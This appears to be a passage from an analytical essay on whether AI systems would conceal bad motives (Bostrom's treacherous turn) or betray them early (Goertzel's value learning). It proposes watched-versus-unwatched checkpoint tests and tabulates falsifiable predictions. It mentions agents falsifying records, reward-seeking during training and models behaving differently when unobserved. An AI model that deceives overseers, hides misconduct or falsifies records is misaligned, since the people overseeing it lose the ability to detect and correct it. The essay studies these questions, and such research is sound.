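In *Superintelligence*, a review article with the same short title as Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He objects to arguing from the range of all possible minds, because developers will build AI systems, teach them and work with them rather than pick a mind at random. He suggests experiments on AI below human level to find out when treacherous turns occur and whether a close relationship between a system and its creators makes them less likely.

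In an essay for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, Goertzel offers what he calls the Value Learning Thesis as a reason for his optimism. It concerns a system that grows from below human intelligence to about the human level while people consistently teach it human values through everyday dealings, and that has little computing power beyond what it needs to do as they ask. Goertzel thinks such a system will very probably come to hold those values, because holding them is easier than faking them.

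Bostrom and Yudkowsky often argue that human values are so complicated that an AI is unlikely to end up with them by chance. Goertzel replies that the same complexity makes the values hard to imitate. He argues that a liar has to keep adding lies and making them consistent, and that people who live for a long time in a foreign culture often adopt its ways sincerely. He allows that this may hold more for some AI designs than others, and he calls his theses only very weakly justified.

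The essay also discusses an argument by Richard Loosemore, another critic of Bostrom. Suppose an AI fully understands that drugging people is not what its programmers mean by making them happy, but drugs them anyway. Loosemore asks why such a machine would not have shown the same fault much earlier, for example by writing a sonnet when someone asked it to move a block.

Early tests catch a machine that regularly acts against its own understanding of its instructions, but not one with a proxy drive. Bostrom's AI has a drive to please its sponsor, and moving the right block pleases the sponsor, so the AI passes every early test for the same reason that the maze agent reaches every red door.

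Commentators use the term "sordid stumble" for the view, opposed to Bostrom's, that a badly motivated system will give itself away before it can deceive. Goertzel's argument supports only part of this view. If deception is hard, a weak system will struggle to hide misconduct, but it may not have misbehaved at all. The apes in Soares's story neither pretended to pursue fitness nor visibly worked against it. Anyone who relies on the sordid stumble therefore also has to show that the system's bad motives will lead to bad behaviour while it is still poor at deception.

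The condition about computing power may not hold either. Developers now let models reason at length and work for hours or days, which gives them more room to plan a deception than Goertzel's learner has. But longer work also creates more records that a false story has to match.

### Which mapping each argument needs

Bostrom's argument about pretence works best when the ancestor is an earlier checkpoint. The dangerous AI he describes is a single system that becomes more intelligent under observation, and it needs to keep its goal as its abilities grow. If developers start the next release from new random weights, a hidden goal in the current release doesn't automatically carry over.

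In his example of the sponsor and the electrodes, even a learner with fixed weights could turn on its sponsor once it had more information or better tools. It would be honest in every early test, so a test for deception would find nothing.

Goertzel's argument depends on comparing AI training with learning within a human lifetime. He says his thesis applies to human children as well as to most realistic AI systems. The teachers have to be present while the learner's values form and see its mistakes in time to correct them. The peeking experiments with young children support his claim about the order of events, but they don't show that catching a lie teaches a child to be honest.

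Earlier releases also provide some support for the stumble, because models have misbehaved in public and developers have caught them. In the Hugging Face case, agents also tried to falsify records, and investigators found out. This looks more like a four-year-old's lie than a treacherous turn. But people can report only the attempts at concealment they discover, so the known cases would look like this even if other systems had successfully hidden their conduct.

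Checkpoints offer a better way to test the order. Researchers could offer a harmless prize, such as permission to print a certain message, that a model can get only by breaking its instructions. They would test each checkpoint twice, once when it has good reason to think people are watching and once when it has good reason to think nobody is. On Goertzel's view, early checkpoints should break their instructions in both conditions, and any concealment should appear later. If Bostrom is right, rule-breaking should appear first in the unwatched condition, or not at all until the model expects to get away with it for good. The test depends on convincing the model that nobody is watching, which becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests.

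### Predictions that could fail

Each mapping also makes its own prediction about early signs, and the last column gives an observation that would count against it.

| Ancestor | What the later system inherits | Predicted precursor | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | The weights, with any drive that later training has not removed | A motive that forms early, often with no misconduct | A drive in the final model that good tests can't find until late in the run |
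| Smaller model | Usually nothing directly, though the two share methods and data | A weaker or rarer form of the larger model's fault, or at least the same motive | A fault that appears suddenly with size even on a fine measure, or gets weaker as models grow |
| Previous model generation | Code and methods, often model-written text, and sometimes weights | Visible misconduct in use, until developers correct it or the model conceals it | A serious new fault that earlier releases, including competitors', did not show on the same tests |
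| Earlier stage of within-lifetime learning | Code and rewards, while knowledge and most motives form during the run | Clumsy misconduct first and better concealment later | Checkpoints that can hide their misconduct as soon as it begins |
| Same learner with less culture | The same weights and drives, with more time, tools, information or contact | A motive that tests can find before the model has the means to act on it | Misconduct in a wider setting from a motive that thorough tests in the narrow one did not reveal |

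There is already evidence against some of these predictions. Reward-seeking grew during the o3 run instead of being strongest early on, which counts somewhat against the checkpoint row. The traffic agent began parking on the slip road above a certain size, which counts against the second row, or at least its claim about behaviour.

The claims about motives are harder to refute because, when a test finds no motive in an early checkpoint, a defender can always say the test failed to separate the drive from the target. To make the prediction testable, researchers would have to choose the test in advance and show that it detects the drive in a model known to have it, as Højmark's team did with a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. If that test found nothing in the early checkpoints, the defender would have to explain why a method that works on one model fails on another.
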